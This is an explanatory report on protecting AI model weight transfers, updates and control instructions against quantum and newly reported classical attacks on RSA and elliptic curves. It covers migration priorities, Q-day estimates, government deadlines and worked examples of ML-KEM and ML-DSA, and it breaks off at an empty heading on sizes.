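# Post-quantum protection of AI model weight transfers and developer update channels

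## What is sent to an AI system and how a quantum computer could expose or forge it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers copy the file from the computers that trained the model to other data centres, to customers and sometimes to machines with no network connection. They later send updates the same way, along with control instructions, which are messages that stop a running system or change what it may do. Cryptography keeps outsiders from reading this material in transit and from inserting files or commands of their own. Much of this protection relies on "classical" public-key cryptography, mainly RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Post-quantum cryptography replaces those methods with ones that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers believe can resist quantum computers.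 Q-day is the day a quantum computer can break the classical public-key methods in common use.

### One model and its delivery route

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 10^12 bytes, at one byte per parameter. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the repository at 958.52 GB. Size depends equally on the number of bytes per parameter. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters with weights in a four-bit format, which would come to 1.4 TB. The actual download is about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, presumably because it includes scaling factors and stores parts of the model at higher precision.

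The example model first goes from its training cluster to a data centre that will serve it to users. Sending the whole terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes on a 10-gigabit line. The developer needs secrecy because anyone who copies the file has the model. The data centre needs proof of origin because weights altered by an attacker would load and run much like the real ones. It also needs freshness, meaning assurance that the file is the current one and not a genuine older one that someone has resent.

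Next, a customer such as a bank installs the model on its own machines. The developer then sends updates, which may include retrained weights, patched software or a new list of tools the model may use. How much secrecy these transfers need depends on the developer's business model. Anyone may download Kimi K3, so its weights need no secrecy, but a customer still wants to know that the file came from Moonshot AI. Checking that an update is current matters more here than in the data centre, because an attacker who replays an old, genuine update can bring back a flaw that the developer has since fixed. The developer also sends control instructions, which may be only a few hundred bytes long and contain nothing confidential. However, a forged instruction could lift a restriction, and a replayed "resume" instruction could restart a model that the developer had stopped.

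Finally, people sometimes carry a model by hand to a device with no outside connection. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026; quoted in van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*) describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos with armed security and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. A disconnected device can check a delivery only against keys it already holds, and it cannot check with a server whether any of those keys has since been withdrawn. Its clock may also be wrong, so to confirm that a delivery is current, it may have to rely on a stored version number that only goes up.

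### The cryptography on the route

Symmetric encryption protects the bulk of the data. The sender and receiver share a secret key, typically 128 or 256 random bits, which the sender uses to scramble the data and the receiver uses to unscramble it. The usual algorithm is AES, and the number in "AES-256" is the key length in bits. AES is commonly used with a short authentication tag, which lets the receiver detect any change made by someone without the key.

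The two ends get that key through key agreement, a procedure for establishing a shared secret over a line that others can read. In the Diffie-Hellman version, everyone knows a prime p and a number g. The data centre picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing g^a by p). The training cluster picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper sees both transmitted numbers but needs a or b to compute the shared secret. Recovering a from g^a mod p is the discrete logarithm problem, and no publicly known method solves it on ordinary computers at the sizes in use. Elliptic-curve versions work the same way but use points on a curve and much shorter numbers. With RSA, one side instead encrypts a random key with the other side's public key, which contains the product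 of two large primes, and only someone who knows the primes can decrypt the random key. ML-KEM, the main post-quantum replacement, also gives both ends a shared secret but uses different mathematics.

Hashing detects accidental or malicious changes to the file. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-384, for example, reduces the 1 TB file to 48 bytes. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to build a different file with the same fingerprint as the original. However, a hash doesn't prove where the file came from, because an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the fingerprint.

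The developer signs the file's fingerprint with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A signature by itself does not show that an update is recent, since the signature on last year's update is still valid this year. The developer has to include a version number, a date or a one-time challenge in the signed data, and the receiver has to check it.

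The data centre also needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, to confirm that the key it uses is the developer's. A certificate authority signs the certificate, often with a key that has its own certificate from a higher authority. This chain ends at a root of trust, a public key that the system accepts without further proof because someone installed it with the operating system or fixed it in a chip. To check the developer's certificate, the receiver verifies each signature in turn up to the root. Anyone who can sign with the root's private key can therefore forge certificates at every level below it. The authorities, certificates and rules together make up the public-key infrastructure (PKI).

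When the cluster sends the weights over TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, most of these parts run in sequence. The cluster and the data centre's server first perform a key agreement. The server signs a record of that exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, so the cluster can verify which server it is dealing with. The cluster then encrypts the terabyte of weights with AES.

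### What Shor's algorithm breaks and Grover's leaves standing

Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently. His factoring method looks for the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7. Their remainders on division by 15 are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. If a starting number gives an unusable period, the method tries another. For the numbers in real RSA keys, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. Finding it is the only step that needs a quantum computer. A related period reveals the secret a in g^a, so Shor's method also breaks Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, along with signatures built on the same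 mathematics.

Fifteen is also the largest number that anyone has factored on a quantum computer "without cheating", according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), though the company warned against using that record to judge how close Q-day is. Longer keys would not solve the problem, because the work in Shor's algorithm grows only as a power of the key length. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, an Internet Engineering Task Force guide by Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, notes that a safe RSA key would have to be many gigabytes long. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for US national security systems, also rejects larger RSA and elliptic-curve keys as a solution in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024).

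AES and hash functions have no such pattern to exploit. The best general quantum attack on them is Lov Grover's search algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps. That cuts the search for a 128-bit key from 2^128 steps to 2^64, but the steps must run one after another. At a billion steps a second, which is faster than any foreseeable quantum computer could run them, they would take about 585 years. Adding machines helps little. Banerjee and colleagues explain that 256 quantum computers finish only 16 times sooner than one, and Christof Zalka has shown that no quantum algorithm can do significantly better at this kind of search.

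Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* calls it a misconception that quantum computers halve the strength of symmetric keys. A quantum attack on AES-256 would take 2^128 sequential steps, which leaves an enormous margin, and finding an input to match a given SHA-384 fingerprint would take about 2^192. The NSA's December 2026 memorandum on the post-quantum transition still lists AES-256 and SHA-384 or SHA-512, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*.

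For the example model, the parts vulnerable to a quantum computer are the key agreement that produced the AES key and the signatures on the file and in the certificates. The AES encryption itself and the file's fingerprint remain secure.

A quantum computer may not be the only way to break RSA and elliptic curves. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that US agencies likewise saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent AI advances. But both companies have moved up the migration of their own systems from several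 years away to the first half of 2027. If someone found a practical way to break RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, everything below about Q-day would apply from that date instead.

### Recorded traffic: harvest now, decrypt later

Harvest now, decrypt later means recording encrypted traffic today to decrypt it once that becomes possible. Suppose the developer sends the example model to the data centre this month over TLS 1.3, the current version, with an elliptic-curve key agreement. An attacker with a tap on the fibre copies the opening exchange, about 2 kilobytes, and the encrypted terabyte after it, but cannot yet decrypt the copy. On Q-day, the attacker runs Shor's algorithm on one side's public value from the opening exchange to recover the matching temporary private key. The attacker then uses that key to compute the shared secret and derives every AES key in the session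 from it.

Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, simulated this sequence without a quantum computer. They patched the encryption software to write out the temporary private keys that a quantum computer would recover, then rebuilt the session keys from only those and the recorded traffic. The rebuilt keys matched and decrypted the traffic. This confirms that the steps after key recovery work, but it does not show when anyone will be able to run Shor's algorithm at this scale. TLS 1.3 can change its AES keys partway through a session, but it derives each new key from the last with no fresh randomness, so one recovered secret is enough to decrypt a session of any length. A developer who splits the terabyte across several connections, each with its own full key agreement, forces the attacker to run Shor's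 algorithm separately for each.

Storing an intercepted transfer until a quantum computer can decrypt it costs little. Encrypted data do not compress, so the attacker has to store the full terabyte, but Blanco-Romero and colleagues price cloud storage at about $12 per terabyte a year and tape at a one-time $5.25 per terabyte. Keeping the example model in the cloud for ten years would cost around $120. These figures exclude the cost of interception, which is probably the hard part, since the attacker needs a fibre tap, a cooperative network operator or access inside a data centre. An attacker with that access could spot a terabyte leaving a known AI developer without much difficulty, because the network addresses and the volume are visible without decrypting anything. CBS News reported that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later with a quantum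 computer, though the agency was speaking of encrypted data in general and not of model weights.

Protection against this attack has to be in place before the transfer. Replacing keys afterwards doesn't protect the attacker's copy, which can still be decrypted with the old secret. The developer can then only hope that the weights have lost their value by the time the attacker can decrypt them.

Delivering the model on a physical drive prevents interception over the network, but a quantum computer may still expose it. If the developer encrypted the drive with an AES key and encrypted that key with the recipient's RSA public key, anyone who copies the drive in transit can keep the copy until a quantum computer can break RSA, then recover the AES key and decrypt the model. If a courier carries the AES key separately instead, there is no RSA-encrypted key for Shor's algorithm to break.

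### Signatures: trust now, forge later

*What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?* describes the risk that a quantum computer will let someone forge RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, the kinds in use today, and presents it as the counterpart of harvest now, decrypt later. The NSA calls such threats "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

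Suppose the disconnected device has the developer's elliptic-curve public key fixed in its hardware. Before Q-day, recording every update ever sent does not help an attacker forge one. On Q-day, the attacker runs Shor's algorithm on the public key, which was never secret, and obtains the private key. The attacker then alters the weights, gives them a higher version number than any genuine release, signs them and gets the drive to the device. The update passes every check, including the version check meant to guarantee freshness. The attacker can also forge a signed instruction to lift a restriction on the bank's machines. One computation is enough to forge updates for every device that trusts the same key, whereas decrypting recorded traffic requires at least one computation per session.

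Forging a signature years after a client checked it does not give an attacker access to the original connection. The deadline for replacing these signatures is therefore Q-day, not the date of the transfer. By then, the devices that check signatures must stop accepting updates that carry only the old kind. Otherwise an attacker can forge an old signature, even if the developer adds a post-quantum one to every genuine update.

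Forgery also threatens the secrecy of transfers made after Q-day, even if they use post-quantum key agreement. An attacker who can forge a certificate authority's signature can pose as the data centre, complete the key agreement with the training cluster and receive the weights directly. The attacker must be able to intercept and alter traffic during the transfer, whereas harvesting only requires recording it.

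Signatures have a later deadline than key agreement, but work on them cannot start later because replacing them takes longer. Banerjee and colleagues point out that new key agreement typically requires changes only to the cryptographic library, while new signatures involve certificates, the authorities that issue them, the hardware that stores private keys and the roots of trust. Devices take the longest to change. The NSA warns in its FAQ that the algorithm for checking firmware (the built-in software that starts a device) is often locked in for the life of the system. In a statement of December 2, 2026, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the agency added that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection "could create persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement". The practical deadline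 for the disconnected device in the example is therefore its date of purchase.

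## Deciding which transfers and keys to protect first

A developer can't replace all of its cryptography in one go, so it has to choose where to start. The usual tool for this is an inequality from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the number of years the move to post-quantum cryptography will take, and Z the number of years until Q-day. The owner of the data has a problem if

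X + Y > Z

The developer keeps sending weights under the old key agreement until the move is finished Y years from now, and the last of those transfers has to stay secret for another X years. If Q-day, Z years from now, comes before that period ends, anyone who recorded the transfer can decrypt it while the weights still matter. The exposed transfers are those sent under the old key agreement later than Z − X years from now. If Z − X is negative, they include transfers the developer has already made.

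Y ends when the developer turns off the old methods, which may be long after it turns on the new ones. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) warns that a system that supports ML-KEM but still accepts purely classical connections remains vulnerable, because an attacker who can intercept traffic could force a connection back to the old method.

### Three worked cases

The cases below measure time in years from December 2026 and use two dates for Q-day. The end of 2029 (Z = 3) is about the earliest date that people in the field now discuss, and the end of 2035 (Z = 9) is closer to what most of them assumed until this year.

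The first example is a commercial model whose weights lose their value in two years because competitors overtake it. A developer that runs both ends of the connection might switch its key agreement within a year, so X + Y = 3. That leaves no margin if Q-day comes at the end of 2029, and six years if it comes at the end of 2035. If the switch takes three years instead, a Q-day at the end of 2029 would expose every transfer from the end of 2027 onwards.

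Other weights might stay dangerous or commercially valuable for ten years. Danger can outlast commercial value. Anyone can now download models far better than the best of 2020, but the release of a better model doesn't remove an older one's ability to help someone make a pathogen. With a one-year switch, X + Y = 11, which exceeds Z for both dates. These weights would fail the test even if the developer could switch overnight, because X alone is 10 and the larger Z is 9. A Q-day at the end of 2035 would expose every classical transfer since the end of 2025, and the earlier date would expose every one since the end of 2019. The developer can't protect transfers that have already been recorded, but it can stop making new ones that a quantum computer could decrypt.

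The third case is the disconnected device, sold in mid-2027 with the developer's elliptic-curve verification key fixed in its hardware. The key is public, so there is no secret to keep, and X becomes the device's working life. If that is ten years, an attacker could forge updates from Q-day until mid-2037, a period of seven and a half years if Q-day falls on the early date and one and a half if it falls on the late one. If the manufacturer keeps selling the old design until 2029, the last devices will accept updates signed for the old key until 2039.

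Whether the developer can replace the key in devices it has already sold matters most here. If it can, X drops to zero, because a forged signature harms only a device that still accepts it, and the developer only has to finish replacing the key before Q-day. If it can't, the only remedy is new hardware.

### How soon Q-day could come

Two papers from March 2026 sharply reduced the estimated size of the quantum computer an attacker would need. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are error-prone, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. An attack's running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are basic logic operations that take a lot of computing resources to perform reliably.

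*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum computing group, estimates the resources a quantum computer would need to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. One version of the attack needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The team calculated that either version could run on a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

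*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the company Oratomic that uses individual atoms held in place by laser light. The atoms can move next to one another during the computation, which allows much denser error correction. The design needs far fewer qubits but is far slower.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break one 256-bit key | Keys per year |
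|---|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, smallest machine | 9,739 | about 900 days | 0.4 |
| Cain and colleagues, balanced machine | 11,961 | about 264 days | 1.4 |
| Cain and colleagues, fastest machine | about 26,000 | about 10 days | 36 |
| Babbush and colleagues, superconducting machine | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | over 20,000 |

Given the paper's figures for the time per gate, a machine with the widely quoted 10,000 qubits would take 900 days, or about two and a half years, to break a single key.

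Both results assume hardware that nobody has built. The Google estimate assumes one error per thousand operations, a flat chip with each qubit connected to four neighbours, and a control system that reacts in 10 microseconds. At that speed, with 50% added for overhead, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. An attacker who runs the first half of the algorithm in advance could finish about 9 minutes after seeing the public key. The calculation is for the curve that Bitcoin uses rather than P-256, which is common in web certificates, but Babbush and colleagues expect similar curves to take about as long.

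They also withheld the circuit to avoid helping attackers. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that performs the main step correctly on 9,000 random test inputs. It supports the counts of logical qubits and gates but can't support the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on the hardware.

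The Oratomic estimate assumes error rates slightly below one in a thousand and one round of error correction every millisecond, whereas a recent experiment needed several milliseconds. Cain and colleagues call the 26,000-qubit estimate preliminary because it relies on running many operations in parallel, which researchers have tested only on a small scale. Oratomic's running times also use gate counts from the Google paper, so an error in those counts would carry over. Cloudflare (2026) described the two results as independent advances, which is accurate only for the work on error correction.

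The main reason to expect a later date is that existing machines fall far short of these designs. Researchers have run error-corrected computations on up to about 500 atoms. They have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not yet computed with them. No one has yet combined large arrays, accurate gates, fast measurement and the continuous replacement of lost atoms in one machine. Cloudflare acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that any type of quantum computer can scale. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, wrote only that such a machine may arrive "in the coming decade" (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

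Others are planning for an earlier date. Google has set a 2029 target for its own migration, which Cloudflare takes as a sign that Google worries about a Q-day as soon as 2030. The technology chief of IBM's quantum-safe business can't rule out attacks on high-value targets in 2029. The public may get little warning, because Google has stopped publishing its best circuits. Waiting for quantum computers to beat ordinary ones at factoring would be a poor plan, because Cloudflare says even conservative estimates put Q-day less than three years after that.

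It is still uncertain when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption, but preparing for 2029 is safer than preparing for 2035. A developer that prepares too early only spends some money sooner than necessary, but it can't take back encrypted weights that attackers recorded before it was ready.

### The discoveries disclosed in December 2026

All of these dates assume that an attacker needs a quantum computer, an assumption that became less certain in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It said AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, and CBS News quoted it as calling these, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA and two other US agencies issued a milder joint statement the same day, but they too expected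 the AI capabilities behind the discoveries to reach criminals and foreign adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

These discoveries include the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic described on 5 December in a joint statement published by OpenAI. The companies said they had found them separately. The weaknesses do not affect the NIST post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the results Anthropic published in November on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The companies plan to migrate their own systems by mid-2027, and critical systems sooner, which suggests Y can be as short as six months for systems a developer controls. The plan is little evidence of what Y is for devices customers already have.

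The companies did not name the algorithms or say how much computing an attack would take, and they are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They also never said that an attack requires a quantum computer. If it doesn't, Z is the time until someone else finds the same weakness and has the resources to exploit it, which could be much shorter than the time until Q-day. Even weights with a two-year life would fail Mosca's test if someone could do this within three years.

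There are hints that ordinary computers may be enough. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, did not see the findings but understands that they include a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis (code-breaking on ordinary computers). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a source he trusts told him of a possible break of P-256, but its nature and extent are unclear, according to UA.News' *Chrome перестанет доверять части HTTPS-сертификатов 15 марта*.

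Google's response also suggests a weakness specific to P-256. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256. Those authorities don't have to switch to post-quantum keys, and Infobae reports that Google's own authority is moving its customers to RSA, which would resist a quantum computer somewhat longer than P-256 but not indefinitely. A three-month deadline for moving from one quantum-vulnerable method to another makes more sense if Google is worried about P-256 in particular, but this is an inference, since its announcement mentions no such weakness.

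According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who received a briefing he could not fully share, advised people to assume that systems using RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable. Cloudflare moved its target for a complete post-quantum migration from 2029 to 2027. Prince's assumption is sensible for a developer that sends weights, because the post-quantum replacement is the same whether the attack comes from a quantum computer or an ordinary one.

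### What an attacker would break first

The first quantum computers able to break keys will be scarce, so their owners will have to choose targets. A weight transfer is a good target because breaking one key exchange exposes the example model's full terabyte, whereas most encrypted sessions hold only a few messages or web pages. The developer may also send the same file to several data centres and customers. An attacker needs to decrypt only one of those transfers, so one unprotected route can expose the model even if all the others are protected.

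Splitting the file across many connections helps only against slow machines. Suppose the developer uses 100 connections, each with its own key exchange. Oratomic's 26,000-qubit machine would need about 1,000 days to break all 100 exchanges one after another, but Google's would need about 38 hours. An attacker might take less time in either case, because some of the work can be shared across several keys.

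A quantum attack also has to be worth the effort to the attacker. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare, quoted in Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), asked why anyone would use a quantum computer while employees still click on malicious links. She expects the first quantum attacks to target only the most valuable keys.

The developer's signing key is one of the first keys to protect, because an attacker who recovers it can forge updates for every device that trusts it. If the servers that run the model accept updates signed with the same key, a forged update could also make them send out the current weights. Decrypting a recorded transfer, by contrast, yields a model that may be several years old.

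### Encryption or authentication first

This is why some companies now put authentication ahead of encryption. In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that once Q-day is close, broken authentication is a catastrophic problem rather than a severe one like leaked data, because an attacker needs only one overlooked trusted key. Google also prioritizes authentication, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). The NSA's December list of actions includes prioritizing firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, MeriTalk reported.

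The US government's schedule for civilian agencies puts encryption first and signatures a year later. The argument for this order is that signatures have the later deadline. Cloudflare made that argument in June, two months after calling authentication the top priority, and concluded that organisations should begin both now.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Cloudflare had already worked on encryption for years, and by April more than 65% of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key agreement, so its remaining work was mostly on authentication. A developer that still sends weights under elliptic-curve key agreement has yet to make the encryption upgrade.

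The speed of the first quantum computers also affects what to protect first. An attacker whose machine takes 264 days to break a key can't impersonate a data centre whose certificate expires after three months, but can break a root key that stays in use for ten years, or the key exchange of a transfer recorded in 2026. If the attacker can break only one or two keys a year, a long-lived signing key will often be a better target than a recorded transfer, so slow machines strengthen the case for replacing those signing keys first.

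An attacker whose machine breaks dozens of keys a day no longer has to choose. Cloudflare suggests that such an attacker might concentrate on recorded traffic, because decrypting it leaves no trace, while a forged signature may reveal the attack. Google's Sophie Schmieg compares this to the secret reading of Enigma messages in the Second World War. This reasoning makes encryption more urgent, but it relies on a guess about how a careful spy would behave. A saboteur with the same machine would have no reason to avoid forging updates.

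Nobody knows whether fast or slow quantum computers will arrive first. On fast machines, Babbush and colleagues expect attacks on keys used only briefly to become possible at about the same time as attacks on keys that have been public for years. On slow machines, they expect the long-exposed keys to be broken first.

A developer can switch its weight transfers to post-quantum key agreement within months, while starting the longer work on signatures. Only a developer without the staff to do both has to choose, and it should finish the key agreement first unless its transfers already have post-quantum protection.

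### Government deadlines

The main US deadlines come from the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. The order is numbered 14412 in the official Federal Register text but 14409 in the copy on the White House website, and several companies and news outlets repeated 14409.

Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* summarises the separate rules for national security systems. The Department of War has its own dates, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Department of War Unveils Enterprise Post-Quantum Cryptography Strategy*. After the NSA's warning, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated a target for organisations with valuable data or critical systems.

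| Who | Date | What | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | 2027 | Quantum-resistant algorithms in all new purchases | Mondaq |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key agreement | White House |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | White House |
| US federal contractors covered by a planned rule | 31 December 2030 | Compliance with NIST standards, including post-quantum ones | White House |
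| US Department of War | 31 December 2030 | Full support for post-quantum cryptography | Quantum Computing Report |
| US Department of War | 31 December 2031 | Complete transition | Quantum Computing Report |
| US civilian agencies, remaining systems | 2035 | Complete migration | Vought |
| US national security systems, all | 2035 | Quantum resistance throughout | Mondaq |
| UK organisations with high-value data, critical systems or complex dependencies | 1 January 2031 | Highest-priority migration work (NCSC recommendation) | IBTimes UK |

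Most AI developers have no direct legal duty to follow any of these. Once officials write the contractor rule, it could apply to developers that sell to the US government. The executive order called for a draft within 180 days, by 19 December 2026.

The dates are also a poor guide for weights. A developer that kept classical key agreement until the end of 2030 would then be using it to send weights that have to stay secret for ten years, until the end of 2040. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey warned in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* that usable quantum computers could arrive before the 2031 target. Governments also chose most of these dates before anyone outside the AI companies and a few agencies knew about the new weaknesses.

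### An order of work

Cloudflare advises against waiting for a complete inventory of every algorithm in every product, which can be out of date by the time someone finishes it. It suggests asking what would happen if an attacker broke a given system and how likely that is. For the example model, that leads to roughly this order:

1. Switch the key agreement on every route that carries secret weights, starting with lines that leave the developer's own buildings and with the models that will stay valuable or dangerous longest. Encrypted drives belong here too if an RSA or elliptic-curve key protects the AES key. Until a route is ready, the developer should keep long-lived weights off it.
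2. Stop shipping devices that can check only classical signatures. This has to happen alongside the first step, because each sale creates a risk that may last as long as the device.
3. Replace the signing keys and roots of trust that systems already in use rely on, beginning with those that can authorise software on the servers that hold weights or instructions that lift a restriction. A shutdown command needs the same protection if a forged "resume" could undo it.
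4. Replace short-lived server certificates. A slow quantum computer would struggle to break their keys in time, but a fast one, or a weakness that ordinary computers can exploit, would remove that advantage.
5. Move the transfers that need no secrecy, such as downloads of openly published weights. Their encryption can wait, but the signatures on those files belong with the third step.

The bank's installation is the hardest to place in this order because the developer controls only one end of the transfer. The developer may be ready in six months and still have to wait years for the bank to replace its equipment, in which case Y is the bank's migration time. For weights that must stay secret for ten years, the developer may have to make post-quantum key agreement a condition of delivery.

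## Choosing post-quantum algorithms

A developer that requires post-quantum key agreement for delivery has to tell the bank which algorithm to install, and it also needs a signature algorithm for later updates. NIST has published ML-KEM for key agreement (FIPS 203) and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures (FIPS 204 and 205). ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA depends only on a hash function. Researchers attacked lattice cryptography repeatedly in 2026, some of them with AI models, so the choice depends largely on how much a developer can still trust lattices and where it can avoid them.

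### ML-KEM in small numbers

ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. Two equations in two unknowns are easy to solve by eliminating one unknown. But if each equation contains a small random error, elimination amplifies the errors, and with hundreds of unknowns they grow large enough to hide the answer.

A toy version uses two unknowns and arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. The training cluster opens the connection, so it generates the keys. It publishes a random table with the rows (37, 81) and (64, 15). It picks a secret pair of small numbers, (2, 1), and two small errors, 1 and −1. The first row gives 37×2 + 81×1 + 1 = 156, which becomes 56, and the second gives 64×2 + 15×1 − 1 = 142, which becomes 42. The public key is the table together with (56, 42).

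The data centre now encapsulates, which in this toy example means sending one secret bit, here a 1. It picks its own small numbers, (1, 2), and three small errors: 1, −1 and 1. Working down the table's columns, it gets 37×1 + 64×2 + 1 = 166, which reduces to 66, and 81×1 + 15×2 − 1 = 110, which reduces to 10. It then combines the other half of the public key with the same small numbers and adds 50 because the bit is a 1 (it would leave out the 50 for a 0). This gives 56×1 + 42×2 + 1 + 50 = 191, which reduces to 91. It sends 66, 10 and 91.

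To decapsulate, the cluster applies its secret to the first two numbers and gets 66×2 + 10×1 = 142, which is 42 modulo 100. It subtracts 42 from 91 and gets 49, which is much closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is a 1. If the data centre had sent a 0, the cluster would have got −1, which is close to 0. The method works because the data centre's 41, before it added the 50, and the cluster's 42 both approximate the same product of the table with the two secrets. The errors account for the difference between them.

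An eavesdropper could break the toy example by trying every pair of small numbers. In ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, the secret has 1,024 numbers between −2 and 2, the arithmetic is modulo 3,329, and each exchange carries 256 bits. The accumulated errors flip a bit in fewer than one exchange in 2^170.

The real algorithm also has a defence against tampering. The data centre hashes a random 32-byte value together with a hash of the public key to produce both the shared key and a seed for all its small numbers. After decrypting the random value, the cluster repeats the computation and compares the result with what it received. If even one bit differs, it carries on with a useless pseudorandom key and reports no error. Without this step, an attacker could send thousands of slightly altered messages and work out the secret by seeing which ones failed.

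The designers kept ML-KEM small by giving the table a pattern. The 1,024 secret numbers form four polynomials with 256 coefficients each. Multiplying by one polynomial is the same as multiplying by a 256-by-256 table whose rows are shifted copies of one another, with some signs flipped, so only 256 of its 65,536 numbers are independent. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice, or more exactly a module lattice of degree 256 and rank 4. ML-KEM-512 and ML-KEM-768 have the same degree but ranks of 2 and 3. The most important attack of 2026, discussed below, depends very differently on degree and rank.

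### Signatures from lattices and from hashes

An ML-DSA public key also consists of a table and the product of that table with a small secret, plus errors. To sign a file's fingerprint, the developer picks a random mask, multiplies the table by it, rounds the result and hashes it with the fingerprint. The hash determines a challenge c. The signature contains c and a response z, which equals the mask plus c times the secret. The receiver multiplies the table by z and subtracts c times the second part of the public key. Rounding removes nearly all the effect of the errors, so the receiver gets the developer's rounded result and can check that hashing it with the fingerprint gives the same c. A forger who doesn't know the secret would have to find a small z that passes this check, which is a hard lattice problem.

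Some responses would leak information about the secret. Suppose the mask lies between −100 and 100, and c times the secret lies between −2 and 2. A response of 102 would reveal both values, since only 100 + 2 produces it. The developer therefore discards any response above 98 or below −98 and tries again with a new mask. Real ML-DSA signing takes about four or five tries on average.

Hash-based signatures start from a simpler scheme for signing one bit. The developer picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each, then signs by revealing the secret that matches the bit. Signing a 256-bit fingerprint reveals 256 secrets of 32 bytes each, or 8 KB. Each key can safely sign only once, because a second signature would reveal both secrets wherever the two fingerprints differ, and an attacker could combine them to forge other signatures.

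LMS and XMSS, two older standards, make this practical by compressing the one-time signature and gathering many one-time keys under a single public key. With about a million keys, the developer hashes the public halves together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and after 20 rounds has one hash left. That hash is the public key, and each signature includes the 20 hashes that link its one-time key to it. The developer must never use a one-time key twice, so it has to keep track of which keys it has used. SLH-DSA doesn't require this because it picks at random from an enormous number of keys, each of which can safely be used a few times, but its signatures are much larger.

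### Sizes and the backup to ML-KEM

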